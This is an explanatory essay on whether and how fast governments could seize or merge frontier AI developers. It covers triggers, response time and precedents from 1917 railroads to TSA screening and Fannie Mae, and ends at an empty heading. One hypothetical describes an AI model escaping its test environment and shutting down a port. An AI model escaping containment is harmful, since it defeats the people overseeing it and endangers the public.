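# What could make governments seize or merge frontier AI developers, and could they do it in time?

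## What state consolidation means and what it would take to happen in time

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. As of December 2026, the leading ones are companies, nearly all in the United States or China. The main American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok); Meta also trains large models. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Some investors hold shares in more than one of these firms, but no owner controls more than one. The firms compete for customers, researchers and computer chips, and each has its own training plans.

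State consolidation means that a government brings separate frontier AI efforts under one authority by seizing the companies, merging them, or directing them as one project. The idea has had official backing in Washington. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

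Nationalization is related to consolidation but distinct from it. In hard nationalization, the state takes ownership of an AI company or direct command of its development. In soft nationalization, the company stays private while the state increasingly controls it through contracts, reviews, orders and access rules. Nationalizing one developer and leaving its rivals alone would not be consolidation. A government could also consolidate the whole industry without buying shares in any company.

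### Why it matters whether there are several developers or one

A company in a race has a reason to cut testing short, since a rival may release first. Each additional developer is also another place from which a dangerous model can leak. A single project would end the domestic race and give one authority the power to impose safeguards. But it would also put a very powerful technology in few hands, and it might alarm other countries into starting their own projects.

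In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) weigh these considerations by comparing a world of lightly regulated private companies with one in which the US government runs a national project. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They rate the national project as lowering the risk of misuse from high to low, but raising the risks of war and of "lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime, from medium to high. They rate the risk that people lose control of the AI as high in both worlds. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and they don't isolate the effect of having one developer, because the national project is also racing for global dominance. A merged project that wasn't racing might be rated differently.

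Security is probably the strongest practical argument for state involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that companies may be unable to keep hostile states from stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without government help. Capability can also leak through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused the six Chinese developers named above of doing this on a large scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies counted billions of tokens (fragments of text) extracted over millions of interactions with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Merging the American companies would not stop distillation if the merged project kept selling access to its models.

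On concentrated power, Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless central project could harm national security more than the present arrangement, and proposes that Congress give an expert board binding authority over the project's main decisions. Others reject a central project altogether. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution prompts calls for central management or state ownership.

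### From oversight to ownership

Ownership and control often lie with different parties. The US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but a private-sector partner operates it. Conversely, the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, might allow the US government to command companies it does not own. In a scenario Hastings-Woodhouse describes, the government compels a company to accept a contract, then directs scarce computing resources to that project until nobody else can train a frontier model. Whether the Act permits this is contested.

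State involvement can be placed on one scale, running from light oversight to outright ownership.

| Step | What the state gets | Who decides on training and release |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Information on planned training runs and test results | The company |
| Pre-release review | A chance to test a model, and perhaps to delay or block it | The company decides on training; the state has a say on release |
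| Priority access | Early or guaranteed use of a model, or a copy of it | The company, except over the state's own copy |
| Equity stake | A share of the company's value and, on some terms, votes | The company, with the state as one shareholder |
| Command over training and release | Authority to start and stop training and to deploy the result | The state |
| Full ownership | The company itself, with its computers and models | The state, or managers it appoints |

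The United States has already tried the lighter steps. A 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government before training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to disclose the results of certain safety tests. These requirements ended in January 2025. In mid-2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

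The steps are only roughly in order. For example, a small shareholding without votes gives a government less say than a review that can block a release. The important boundary is just below command over training and release, where soft nationalization becomes hard nationalization.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* uses a strict version of that boundary. The paper reports on a forecasting workshop held in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It counts a project as government-led only if the government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and also acquires a copy of the finished model that it can deploy as it sees fit. Officials need not choose the training data or hold the only copy.

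A project can fall short of this test even when the government has substantial power over it. Suppose the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can stop it, but never does, and the company releases the model itself. The project is private because the government has not acquired anything. Or suppose a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with militarily important abilities. The project is still private because the government acquires the model but did not control its development. The two powers together could meet the test. Such a strict test makes the forecasting question clear, but it also means the industry could be classed as wholly private even if the president could halt any training run in the country.

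The scale measures how much control the state has over a company, not how many companies there are. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A month earlier, President Trump had said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026). If all three companies agreed, the government would be a small shareholder in each, but they would remain separate competitors.

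A release ban also leaves the number of separate developers unchanged. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, and the company disabled both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For almost three weeks the state decided what Anthropic could sell, but Anthropic remained a separate company with its own staff and computers.

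### The five forms of a government-led project

The IAPS workshop asked who would build the first AI system that speeds up the algorithmic research of leading AI teams tenfold, a threshold it called AIR-10. In principle one could test for it by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then asking judges who do not know which is which to compare the work. A government-led project to reach that threshold could take five forms:

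- In a consortium, the government coordinates two or more laboratories in one centralised project, whoever owns them. It may fuse them into a single body.
- A single contractor is one private company that willingly signs a contract and does all the work itself.
- A government lab carries the project from beginning to end. The state owns most of such a lab, or its officials make up most of the management or board.
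- With a nationalized company, the project begins at one private laboratory and a government lab finishes it. The state may take the whole firm, only the project team and its resources, or just the half-trained model.
- Under legal compulsion, one private company does all the work because the government has forced it to.

Which category a case falls into depends on timing and consent. A company that willingly signs a contract is still a contractor if the government later orders it to put that contract first. Forcing a company to accept the contract in the first place is compulsion, but informal pressure to sign does not count as force. If a state seizes a company before the decisive training project begins, it has created a government lab.

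Only the consortium joins several developers by definition. The other four forms each involve a single laboratory, and its competitors may carry on as before. For any of those four to amount to state consolidation, the government would also have to absorb the competitors, shut down their frontier work or cut off their computing supply. One workshop participant imagined the government banning AGI research at private companies, then hiring the people who had been doing it into a government lab. Public debate can easily blur this distinction, because "a Manhattan Project for AI" can mean either a generous contract for one firm or the end of private frontier development.

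### Response time and warning time

A trigger is an event that moves a government from watching AI development to taking control of it. Response time is the time from the trigger to functioning state control, and it has four parts.

Recognition lasts until the officials who could act understand that the event calls for control. News can reach them quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Understanding the news can take far longer. Participants in the IAPS workshop worried that officials might not realise a given training run was heading for AIR-10, or might overlook the threshold because it seemed dull and wait for something more striking. One participant disagreed, expecting the government to know enough about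 progress inside the companies to avoid surprise.

Decision means choosing what to do and authorising it. What this requires depends on the form of consolidation. A contract needs money, which participants noted Congress can be slow to grant, whereas a consortium might need only coordination.

Legal transfer is complete once the state holds authority it can enforce. A prohibition can take effect within hours. The June directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was complying. But transferring a company, or the right to run it, involves contracts, compensation and possibly the courts.

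Integration turns legal authority into a working project. Staff from rival companies have to share code and computers under common security rules, and enough of them have to stay. Workshop participants expected old rivalries to hinder a consortium and thought that employees of a nationalized company might resign in protest. One participant added that a project under the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies might have to exclude foreign nationals, which would be a substantial loss because many of them work at the leading laboratories. Integration is complete when officials can in practice start and stop training and deploy the resulting models, and still have the people and machines to continue the work.

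Warning time is the time from the same trigger to transformative capability, meaning AI able to change the economy, science or military power on the scale of an industrial revolution. Forecasters use narrower tests, AIR-10 among them, and a different test gives a different warning time. Consolidation comes in time only if response time is shorter than warning time:

recognition + decision + legal transfer + integration < warning time

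The sum assumes that each part starts when the one before it ends. A government that plans the integration while its lawyers are still at work will finish sooner. The triggering event also affects both the time needed and the time available. Officials would recognize a dramatic event late in development quickly, but they would have less time left to act. An early, ambiguous event would leave them more time but give them less reason to use it.

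In a hypothetical case, an AI model escapes from a company's test environment on 1 January and shuts down a major port. Transformative capability is ten months away, on 1 November, though nobody knows this. Officials need one month to conclude that they must take control, three to settle on a consortium, two to put binding orders in place and six to combine the staff and data centres. The government has full legal authority from 1 July but does not have working control until the following 1 January, two months after transformative capability arrives.

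If officials had drafted the plan and the orders beforehand, the decision and the legal transfer might each have taken one month. The response would then take nine months, and the consortium would be working on 1 October, with a month to spare. A government without a plan could still use its new authority in July to suspend the largest training runs for four months. If that delayed transformative capability equally, to the following March, the twelve-month response would be fast enough, unless a developer in another country had kept training and reached that capability first.

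## Events that could push a government to act

A government's response time starts with a triggering event, but many shocking events never trigger a response. To find out why, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. He called the events that can change policy "focusing events". They are sudden and fairly rare, and they cause or reveal possible harm to a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of them at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to settle the matter quietly first. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

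Attention alone rarely produces a new policy. In 1984 John Kingdon, who studied the US Congress, described policymaking as three streams that usually run separately. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want fixed, which they notice through statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or a crisis. The policy stream consists of proposals that experts and officials have worked out, often long before anyone asked for them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and the public mood. Major change becomes possible during a short "window" when all three meet. A cyberattack could supply the problem, but merging the AI developers would also require a workable plan and a president willing to carry it out.

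Kingdon borrowed from an older "garbage can" model of organisations, in which solutions can exist before the problems they are applied to. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) says that the parts of a decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains that attention jumps quickly from issue to issue, while a serious proposal takes years or decades to mature. By the time officials want a plan, it is too late to write one, so they take whatever is ready, even if its designers had a different problem in mind.

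Several plans for AI were ready in 2026, and they would lead to very different industries. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports a year's work on how to set up and secure a national project of the kind the US-China Commission had recommended. Such a project might well merge the developers. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of each large AI company, according to R Street. The companies would then still compete, but with a shared shareholder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others were calling for a halt, which would stop all the developers.

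Even a huge crisis may change less than it seems to. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) studied how Congress reacted to COVID-19. An $8.3 billion emergency bill became law two days after its introduction, and the $2 trillion CARES Act followed three weeks later. But the laws passed in those first months paid for relief and testing or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none reorganised public health to prevent the next pandemic. Congress can evidently spend very fast, but state consolidation of AI developers would mostly require reorganisation.

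### Seven triggers

A government's response to a triggering event depends on what officials think has gone wrong. The obvious remedy is a rule or a pause if the companies seem reckless, but merging them starts to make sense if they seem too slow, too weak or too exposed to spies.

A warning shot, meaning an AI incident that causes or nearly causes harm but falls short of catastrophe, usually leads to regulation. Investigators trace the harm to a model, the public asks why anyone released it, and officials look for a rule that would have prevented it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act, but the tankers stayed in private hands. American reactors also stayed in private hands after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, Congress made airport screening a federal job.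 A bad enough AI incident could bring a pause, particularly if nobody knew whether other companies' models had the same fault.

A jump in AI capability at home can alarm officials before anyone is hurt. Often the developer raises the alarm by holding a model back, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a company that does this has conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Officials then ask who should approve a release and who should get access first, which leads to rules on testing and access. Merging developers becomes attractive only if officials expect the next jump to be decisive and don't trust several companies to handle it separately.

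A breakthrough by a rival country would make the companies look slow. The standard example is Sputnik. This kind of event favours a merger, because officials would want to combine the companies' chips, researchers and algorithms. A pause would be hard to defend because it would leave the rival ahead. But the government might learn of the breakthrough from intelligence agencies, and the public might hear about it late or never. A president would then have more freedom to act but feel less pressure to do so.

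War would favour a merger more than any other event. It gives the state an overriding goal, emergency powers and a public prepared to accept them, as Pearl Harbor did. The government would probably start by giving the military priority access to chips and data centres. If that left some developers without enough computing power to train new models, the industry could shrink to one project even if no one ordered a merger. If an enemy used AI to shut down a power grid during a war, the public would be angrier at the enemy than at AI, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay whose authors support a halt to frontier development.

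A company that the military depends on may refuse its demands. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in early 2026 because the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials can respond by pressing the company through its contract, looking for a law that compels it, or buying from a competitor. If a willing competitor has a model nearly as good, they don't need to seize the company. One firm's refusal is therefore a reason to compel or replace that firm. It would be a reason to merge developers only if the firm were far ahead, or if employees across the industry refused together.

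Loss of visibility means that officials learn too late about a major training run or a new capability. The simplest remedy is better information, through reporting duties or on-site inspectors, and this may not require a law. The 2025 essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a hypothetical case in which a couple of officials visit each leading laboratory and ask, unofficially, to follow its progress. Such visits would remove one reason for a takeover and help officials recognize a more serious trigger sooner.

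Finally, a developer could run out of money. Schneier and Sanders argued for public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, two months after OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. They argue that frontier models lose their value within months and that free Chinese and open-source competitors hold prices down. If the two companies failed, they propose turning the companies' research arms into something like national laboratories and running their data centres like public utilities. A takeover would be cheaper after a collapse, and shareholders might welcome it. But a rescue loan or a sale to a healthier rival would be simpler, and some readers of the essay replied that buyers would take over what was left without public money. A collapse would also suggest that investors no longer expected transformative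 capability soon, which would weaken the case for an emergency project.

### Lists for Washington and Beijing

The Cairo Review essay expects the US government to move in stages. First it gains visibility through reports and tests, then a say over certain deployments, and then "operational integration", which includes classified development and government direction of computing capacity. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if those stages disappoint the government, or after a crisis. The essay names four triggers that could push Washington to the third stage or beyond:

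- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in cyber operations, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer admits that general release is unsafe.
- Officials learn too late about a training run, capability jump or deployment, or cannot evaluate it for themselves.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access and the right to override the company.
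- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough, a major offshore computing loophole, or evidence that a rival has paired frontier models with military or intelligence systems.

Beijing would consider harder measures under five conditions:

- A company or model becomes strategically indispensable and resists state guidance.
- A major safety or political incident occurs, such as serious cyber misuse, help with biological weapons or large-scale unrest.
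- War or an acute crisis breaks out, over Taiwan for example, or sanctions threaten the supply of computing power.
- American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
- The state loses control of computing because leading developers use offshore clusters, foreign cloud services or foreign capital.

These lists are one analyst's judgment. Only the Chinese list includes an accident, although the essay's conclusion adds a catastrophic cyber or biological incident for both countries. Neither list includes financial collapse.

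Even under these conditions, the essay predicts that Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, more party oversight inside companies and control over who gets computing power. China already has these powers, and an outright takeover might drive away the researchers it needs. Events in either country could also push the other's government to act. If Washington merged its developers after a Chinese breakthrough, Beijing could see the merger as a reason to do the same.

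### Is a takeover inevitable?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case that government intervention is inevitable in June 2024, in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would decide wars. He argues that no government would leave such a weapon to a start-up, and that start-ups could not protect it from Chinese spies. He predicts that as models improve, scientists, executives and officials will come to agree that AGI is close, and that a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese infiltration will then prompt the government to step in. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less "voluntarily", and a few hundred researchers to be working at a secure site by sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

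His model for the result is the Manhattan Project. He also points to the spring of 2020 to show how suddenly a government can change course. The United States went from dismissing COVID-19 to shutting down and spending trillions within weeks. He concedes that the government will again be late and clumsy. But the comparison with 2020 supports only part of his case, because Congress was paying for relief and did not take over or merge companies. Kannegieter (2024) also objected to the technical premise, arguing that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny.

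Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, agree that national security worries will draw the government in, but expect it to choose less drastic measures. They argue mainly that Washington wants only certain kinds of control, such as keeping the technology from China. It can get these without ownership, through reporting rules, security requirements, limits on customers and similar measures, and add more as its worries grow. They regard full nationalization as a last resort. It would mean confronting some of the world's largest companies, whose AI laboratories are closely tied to the rest of their business. Even in their scenario with the most state control, set in 2035, the government buys a single biotech start-up and restricts similar research elsewhere.

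*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, another reply from 2024, compares AI to electricity. Every tank factory needs electric power, but armies never had to nationalize the power industry, because the secrets are in the last steps of making a weapon. The comparison would fail if the model itself were the weapon, because a thief who copied its weights would then have nearly all of it.

The two sides disagree less about ownership than about whether the companies will remain separate. Aschenbrenner does not insist on government ownership, and suggests that the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing. Lighter measures can give a government access, information and better security, but they can't end the race between American companies or combine all their chips for one training run. Cheng and Katzke are therefore probably right as long as officials mainly want access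 and safeguards. Aschenbrenner's prediction becomes more plausible if officials come to fear that they will lose a race, or that the race itself is dangerous. The reviews, release restrictions and talk of equity stakes in 2026 look more like soft nationalization, although the period his prediction covers does not end until 2028.

### How could a state tell that a crash programme would succeed?

Fear of losing a race justifies a crash programme only if extra resources would speed up development. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how anyone could tell whether they would. In 1932, no amount of money would have produced an atomic bomb within three years, because physicists could not yet divide the task into engineering problems, as they could by 1942. Levin and Maas call this later stage the "runway", and say that a problem has more "surface area" when more people can usefully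 work on it at once.

Six proposed signs would indicate that AGI is close enough for an intensive development effort to achieve it. Researchers can list the sub-problems they would need to solve to build it. They can predict how performance rises with computing power, data and training time. Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights. Researchers can pursue several approaches in parallel, and experiments give quick results. Finally, well-informed companies and governments begin to act as if an intensive effort would succeed.

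Of the signs that a crash programme could greatly speed up AI development, spending has changed the most since 2020. No AI laboratory had then secured even a few billion dollars a year, and Levin and Maas took this as evidence that this stage was still some way off. They scaled the peak cost of the Manhattan and Apollo programmes to about $80 billion a year and assumed that only a rich state could pay that much. Four years later, Cheng and Katzke put private funding for frontier AI at more than $1 trillion. Investors may be mistaken, but the companies are already mounting a crash effort of their own, so a state that merely added money might gain little. It could add something new by combining the chips, staff and trade secrets of competing firms, so the case for a state crash programme is increasingly a case for merging them.

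A government could easily misjudge when to act. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993, long before the science was ready. Levin and Maas also warn that the decision could come suddenly. Once officials believe that a sprint to build AGI would work, they will suspect that their rivals believe it too, and may start on weak evidence to avoid being second. There may also be no period in which a sprint would work. If AGI depends on one last unforeseen insight, a merged project would have no special advantage in finding it, and its rivals might have no time to respond.

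### Do warning shots work?

Many people who work on AI risk expect an incident to prompt governments to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* doubts this. It argues that a useful warning shot has to be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and turn against AI development, and a policy must be ready. A pandemic begun with AI's help would shock people, but they might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still haven't settled the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen need not show any trace of the software that helped design it. A cyberattack would be easier to attribute, but developers would reply, as Anthropic already has, that the same models are crucial for defence.

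These criteria describe what it would take to bring about a halt. Consolidation requires less in one respect, because the public does not have to turn against AI. A military success for AI could therefore prompt a merger even if it failed as a warning. If a small force of AI-guided drones destroyed a much larger army, few governments would want less AI, but some might want to take charge of it.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. One commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggested that transformative AI could be the first event alarming enough to make governments act, but that by then it could be too late to take control because the necessary code, models and chips would already be widespread. If AI could do many ordinary jobs years before it could do AI research, the economic shock would warn governments in time to act. If it gained both abilities at about the same time,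 governments would have hardly any warning.

Automated AI research may not look like an event. The Cairo Review essay notes that self-improving AI has no agreed starting point and will not begin with an unmistakable demonstration like the first atomic test. It is closer to what DeLeo and colleagues call a gradually accumulating problem, which people notice through statistics. Their example is avian flu, which spread slowly for years. Policymakers used the time to revise emergency structures and vaccine liability law but made no deeper changes. Much of the evidence of faster AI research is held by the companies, whereas flu cases appeared in public counts.

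Small incidents could also weaken the response to later ones. Police drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* reports regional outrage but no lasting reaction. Near misses are especially easy to dismiss. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* points out that some people will see a minor bug where others see a warning shot, since by definition nothing terrible happened. Disaster research gives some reason to expect the opposite. DeLeo and colleagues cite findings that single events seldom create an opportunity to change policy, but that experience accumulated over several events does. Both effects may be real, since the public could grow used to AI incidents while the officials who handle them gain staff, procedures and legal powers.

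*Warning shots*, a more hopeful essay, argues that governments don't need a catastrophe to act, because AI threatens politicians' own lives, unlike most disasters people compare it with. It notes that governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. The precedent is fair, but scientists had told those governments that a bomb would work. Leaders who hear experts disagree about AI may not feel personally threatened until much later.

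### Predictions

Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft, argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but don't create new policies by themselves. Together with the mechanisms above, this suggests four predictions:

1. Governments that take over an industry or start a crash programme quickly will usually have had a plan, an agency or a draft law beforehand. Several fast takeovers improvised from nothing would count against this.
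2. Accidents and capability jumps at home will lead to release controls and testing, while war and foreign breakthroughs will lead to pooled projects. The prediction fails if Washington, or officials playing out a crisis in a war game, merge companies after a purely domestic incident.
3. Each AI incident will leave the government with more lasting authority than it had before. If its new powers lapse and later incidents draw weaker responses, the dulling effect is stronger.
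4. Faster AI research will not bring about a takeover on its own. A government that took command because of research statistics alone, with no attack, refusal or foreign rival involved, would prove this wrong.

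## How quickly governments have taken over private industries

No government has taken over a frontier AI developer, so the best evidence on response time comes from other industries. In four American cases, the government gained working control of private businesses one day to fourteen months after the triggering event. The Chinese government acted against the financial company Ant Group and the private tutoring industry without taking over the businesses, so those two cases mainly show how fast a government can stop a business activity.

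### Radio and railroads in 1917

The United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917, and President Woodrow Wilson took over the country's radio stations the same day. His order put the Navy in charge of every station it needed for its own communications and let it close the others (State Department, *Executive Order No. 2585*, 1917). A 1912 radio law already gave the president this power in wartime. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) dates the start of the Navy's operational control to 7 April.

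The Navy had wanted the stations for some time. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), a letter he drafted on 30 March but apparently never sent, Daniels called radio a natural government monopoly. Transmitters interfered with one another, so he thought radio would be reliable only if one authority controlled them all. The Navy also had people who could do the work, since it already ran 55 stations when it took over 59 commercial ones. Even before the war it was supervising the stations at Sayville and Tuckerton that exchanged messages with Germany, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918). Daniels did not order the owners of unwanted stations to dismantle them until 16 April.

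Wilson could also have seized the railroads on 6 April, because an army funding law of August 1916 let the president take control of any transport system in wartime. Instead, he let the companies try to coordinate themselves. On 11 April nearly 700 railroad executives promised to run their lines as one system until the war ended, and five of them formed a Railroads' War Board to direct it.

At first this seemed to work. The shortage of empty freight cars fell to 33,000 by July, according to the magazine Financial History (2024). But by early November it was above 148,000, and more than 180,000 loaded cars were standing at East Coast ports.

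In *Railroads and Government* (1922), the economist Frank Haigh Dixon explains why the promise failed. Each company kept serving its own customers. A company that sent freight over a rival's less crowded line lost the revenue, and the law forbade the two to share it. The Justice Department was enquiring into the railroads' agreements while other officials urged them to cooperate. Government departments also marked so much of their freight as urgent that priority shipments at times made up over 80 per cent of the traffic. The board did not order the eastern railroads to pool all their facilities until 24 November.

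About a week later the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, told Congress that either it could suspend most antitrust law so that the companies could operate as one, or the government could take control. Wilson issued a proclamation on 26 December taking control from noon on 28 December. Dixon thinks the companies might have handled the traffic fairly well if Congress had lifted the antitrust restrictions, but that they also needed money. They could not easily raise capital while the government was asking investors to buy war bonds, and their workers wanted higher wages.

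### Why one took a day and the other almost nine months

Wilson had the legal power to seize both industries when the war began, so the delay had other causes. One was the size of the railroad industry, which consisted of 2,905 companies with about 1.7 million employees, according to *Report to the President* (McAdoo, 1918). Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for the government, also had no equivalent of the Navy's radio service to call on.

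But a government can take over a large railway industry quickly. Britain took control of most of its railways within a day of declaring war in August 1914. It had passed a law allowing this in 1871, and a committee of railway managers was ready to take charge. The American government spent most of the nine months before its railway takeover finding out whether voluntary cooperation would be enough. It didn't try this first with radio, because a partial solution would not have ended the interference.

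The legal transfer took two days once Wilson had decided. In the proclamation, Wilson (1917) directed the companies' boards, officers and employees to carry on as usual until McAdoo ordered otherwise. McAdoo divided the country into seven regions and put an experienced railroad executive in charge of each. These executives and the managers under them had to give up their company positions so that they answered only to the government. Congress settled the terms of payment on 21 March 1918, twelve weeks after the seizure.

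Dixon's operating statistics suggest that the railroads had largely recovered by the third full month of federal control. In January 1918, the first full month, the average freight car travelled 18.3 miles a day, compared with 25.3 a year earlier. By March the figure was 24.9, close to the 25.6 of March 1917. The winter had been exceptionally severe, so better weather probably accounts for some of the improvement.

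The government returned the railroads to their owners on 1 March 1920, as EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* notes, and the owners soon abandoned most of the shared terminals. Getting the freight cars back to their owners' lines took longer. Normally about half of them are there, but the share was just over a quarter after a year of federal operation and still only a third at the end of 1920. The government returned the radio stations on the same day as the railroads, but by then the Navy had bought most of the commercial stations on the coast.

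### Airport screening after 11 September 2001

At the time of the attacks of 11 September 2001, private security companies working for the airlines screened passengers at American airports. The government had no agency ready to take over the screening and no law that allowed it to. On 11 October the Senate voted 100 to 0 for federal screeners, but the House of Representatives wanted to leave room for private contractors. President George W. Bush signed a compromise on 19 November, ten weeks after the attacks. The law created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it three months to take charge of screening and a year to staff the checkpoints with federal employees.

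The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) met its first deadline for taking over airport security, on 17 February 2002, but the same screeners were at the checkpoints that day, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Air security now fully in federal hands*. The TSA's *Assumption of Civil Aviation Security Functions and Responsibilities* (2002) explains that the agency would hire the private screening companies itself, supervise their work and gradually bring in its own staff. The TSA had so few staff that the Federal Aviation Administration managed the contracts for it until August.

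Hiring was slow until the summer. In mid-July the agency had 2,475 passenger screeners at work and estimated that it would need up to 33,000 screeners and supervisors. It still met the November deadline at all 429 major airports, having hired more than 44,000 people from 1.4 million candidates, according to Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them* (2002). The government had authority over the checkpoints about five months after the attacks, but it did not run them with its own employees until fourteen months after the attacks.

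Federal screening outlasted the emergency. The law did let airports ask for private screeners again from November 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee home loans, which frees banks to make new ones. In 2008 the two companies had $5.3 trillion of debt and guaranteed securities outstanding, and their losses were growing. *The Appointment of FHFA as Conservator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2008), testimony to the Senate by their regulator, James Lockhart, describes how the crisis unfolded. On 7 July a report by the investment bank Lehman Brothers caused their share prices to fall steeply. Six days later the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, proposed an assistance package.

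President Bush signed a law on 30 July that created a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). The law let the agency place the companies in conservatorship and allowed the Treasury to finance them. Lockhart placed them in conservatorship on 6 September, 38 days after the signing.

The proposal became law in seventeen days, which is very fast, but some of the preparation had already been done. Lockhart had been asking for most of these powers since he took the job. His examiners already knew the companies' accounts, and he had warned Congress about both companies in April.

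Under the conservatorships, the FHFA has held the powers of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's managers, boards and shareholders, while the companies have continued to operate as businesses, according to the agency's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*. Both boards consented to the conservatorships. The FHFA named new chief executives, persuaded the old ones to stay for a time, and set up programmes to keep other staff. The companies opened as normal on Monday, 8 September.

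Putting both companies under one authority did not merge them. They began issuing a common mortgage security only in June 2019, almost eleven years later. The FHFA did not spend all that time trying to combine them, so the delay does not show how quickly it could have done so.

Lockhart said conservatorship would last until the companies were stable. They were still in conservatorship in November 2026, when Pascus reported in *How the push to privatization fell apart* (2026) that the latest effort to end government control had failed.

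### Two Chinese interventions

Ant Group runs Alipay, one of China's main payment services. Its shares were due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, after it raised at least $34 billion in what would have been the world's largest share sale. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. The regulators summoned him and two executives on 2 November and published draft rules for online lending the same day. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, saying that regulatory changes might leave Ant unable to meet the requirements. The Hong Kong listing stopped too.

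The usual explanation is that Ma's speech provoked the decision, which came ten days later. But officials had probably begun drafting the lending rules before he spoke, so they may already have done part of the work. Restructuring the company took much longer. Regulators told Ant in April 2021 to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision, and they fined it about $1 billion in July 2023.

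China's order against for-profit tutoring had no obvious trigger. Officials had long complained that private classes overworked children and cost parents too much. A commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved a new policy on 21 May 2021, and the central offices of the Communist Party and the government published it on 24 July. Companies teaching school subjects to children in compulsory education could no longer make a profit, raise money on the stock market or take foreign investment. Existing companies had until the end of the year to register as non-profits. New Oriental and TAL, two of the largest, had stopped offering these classes by then, though some tutors carried on in secret.

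The Chinese state did not need a new vote in the legislature to act in either case. Officials also did not have to operate Alipay or teach the tutoring companies' classes, and they never did, so neither intervention amounts to state consolidation.

### The intervals compared

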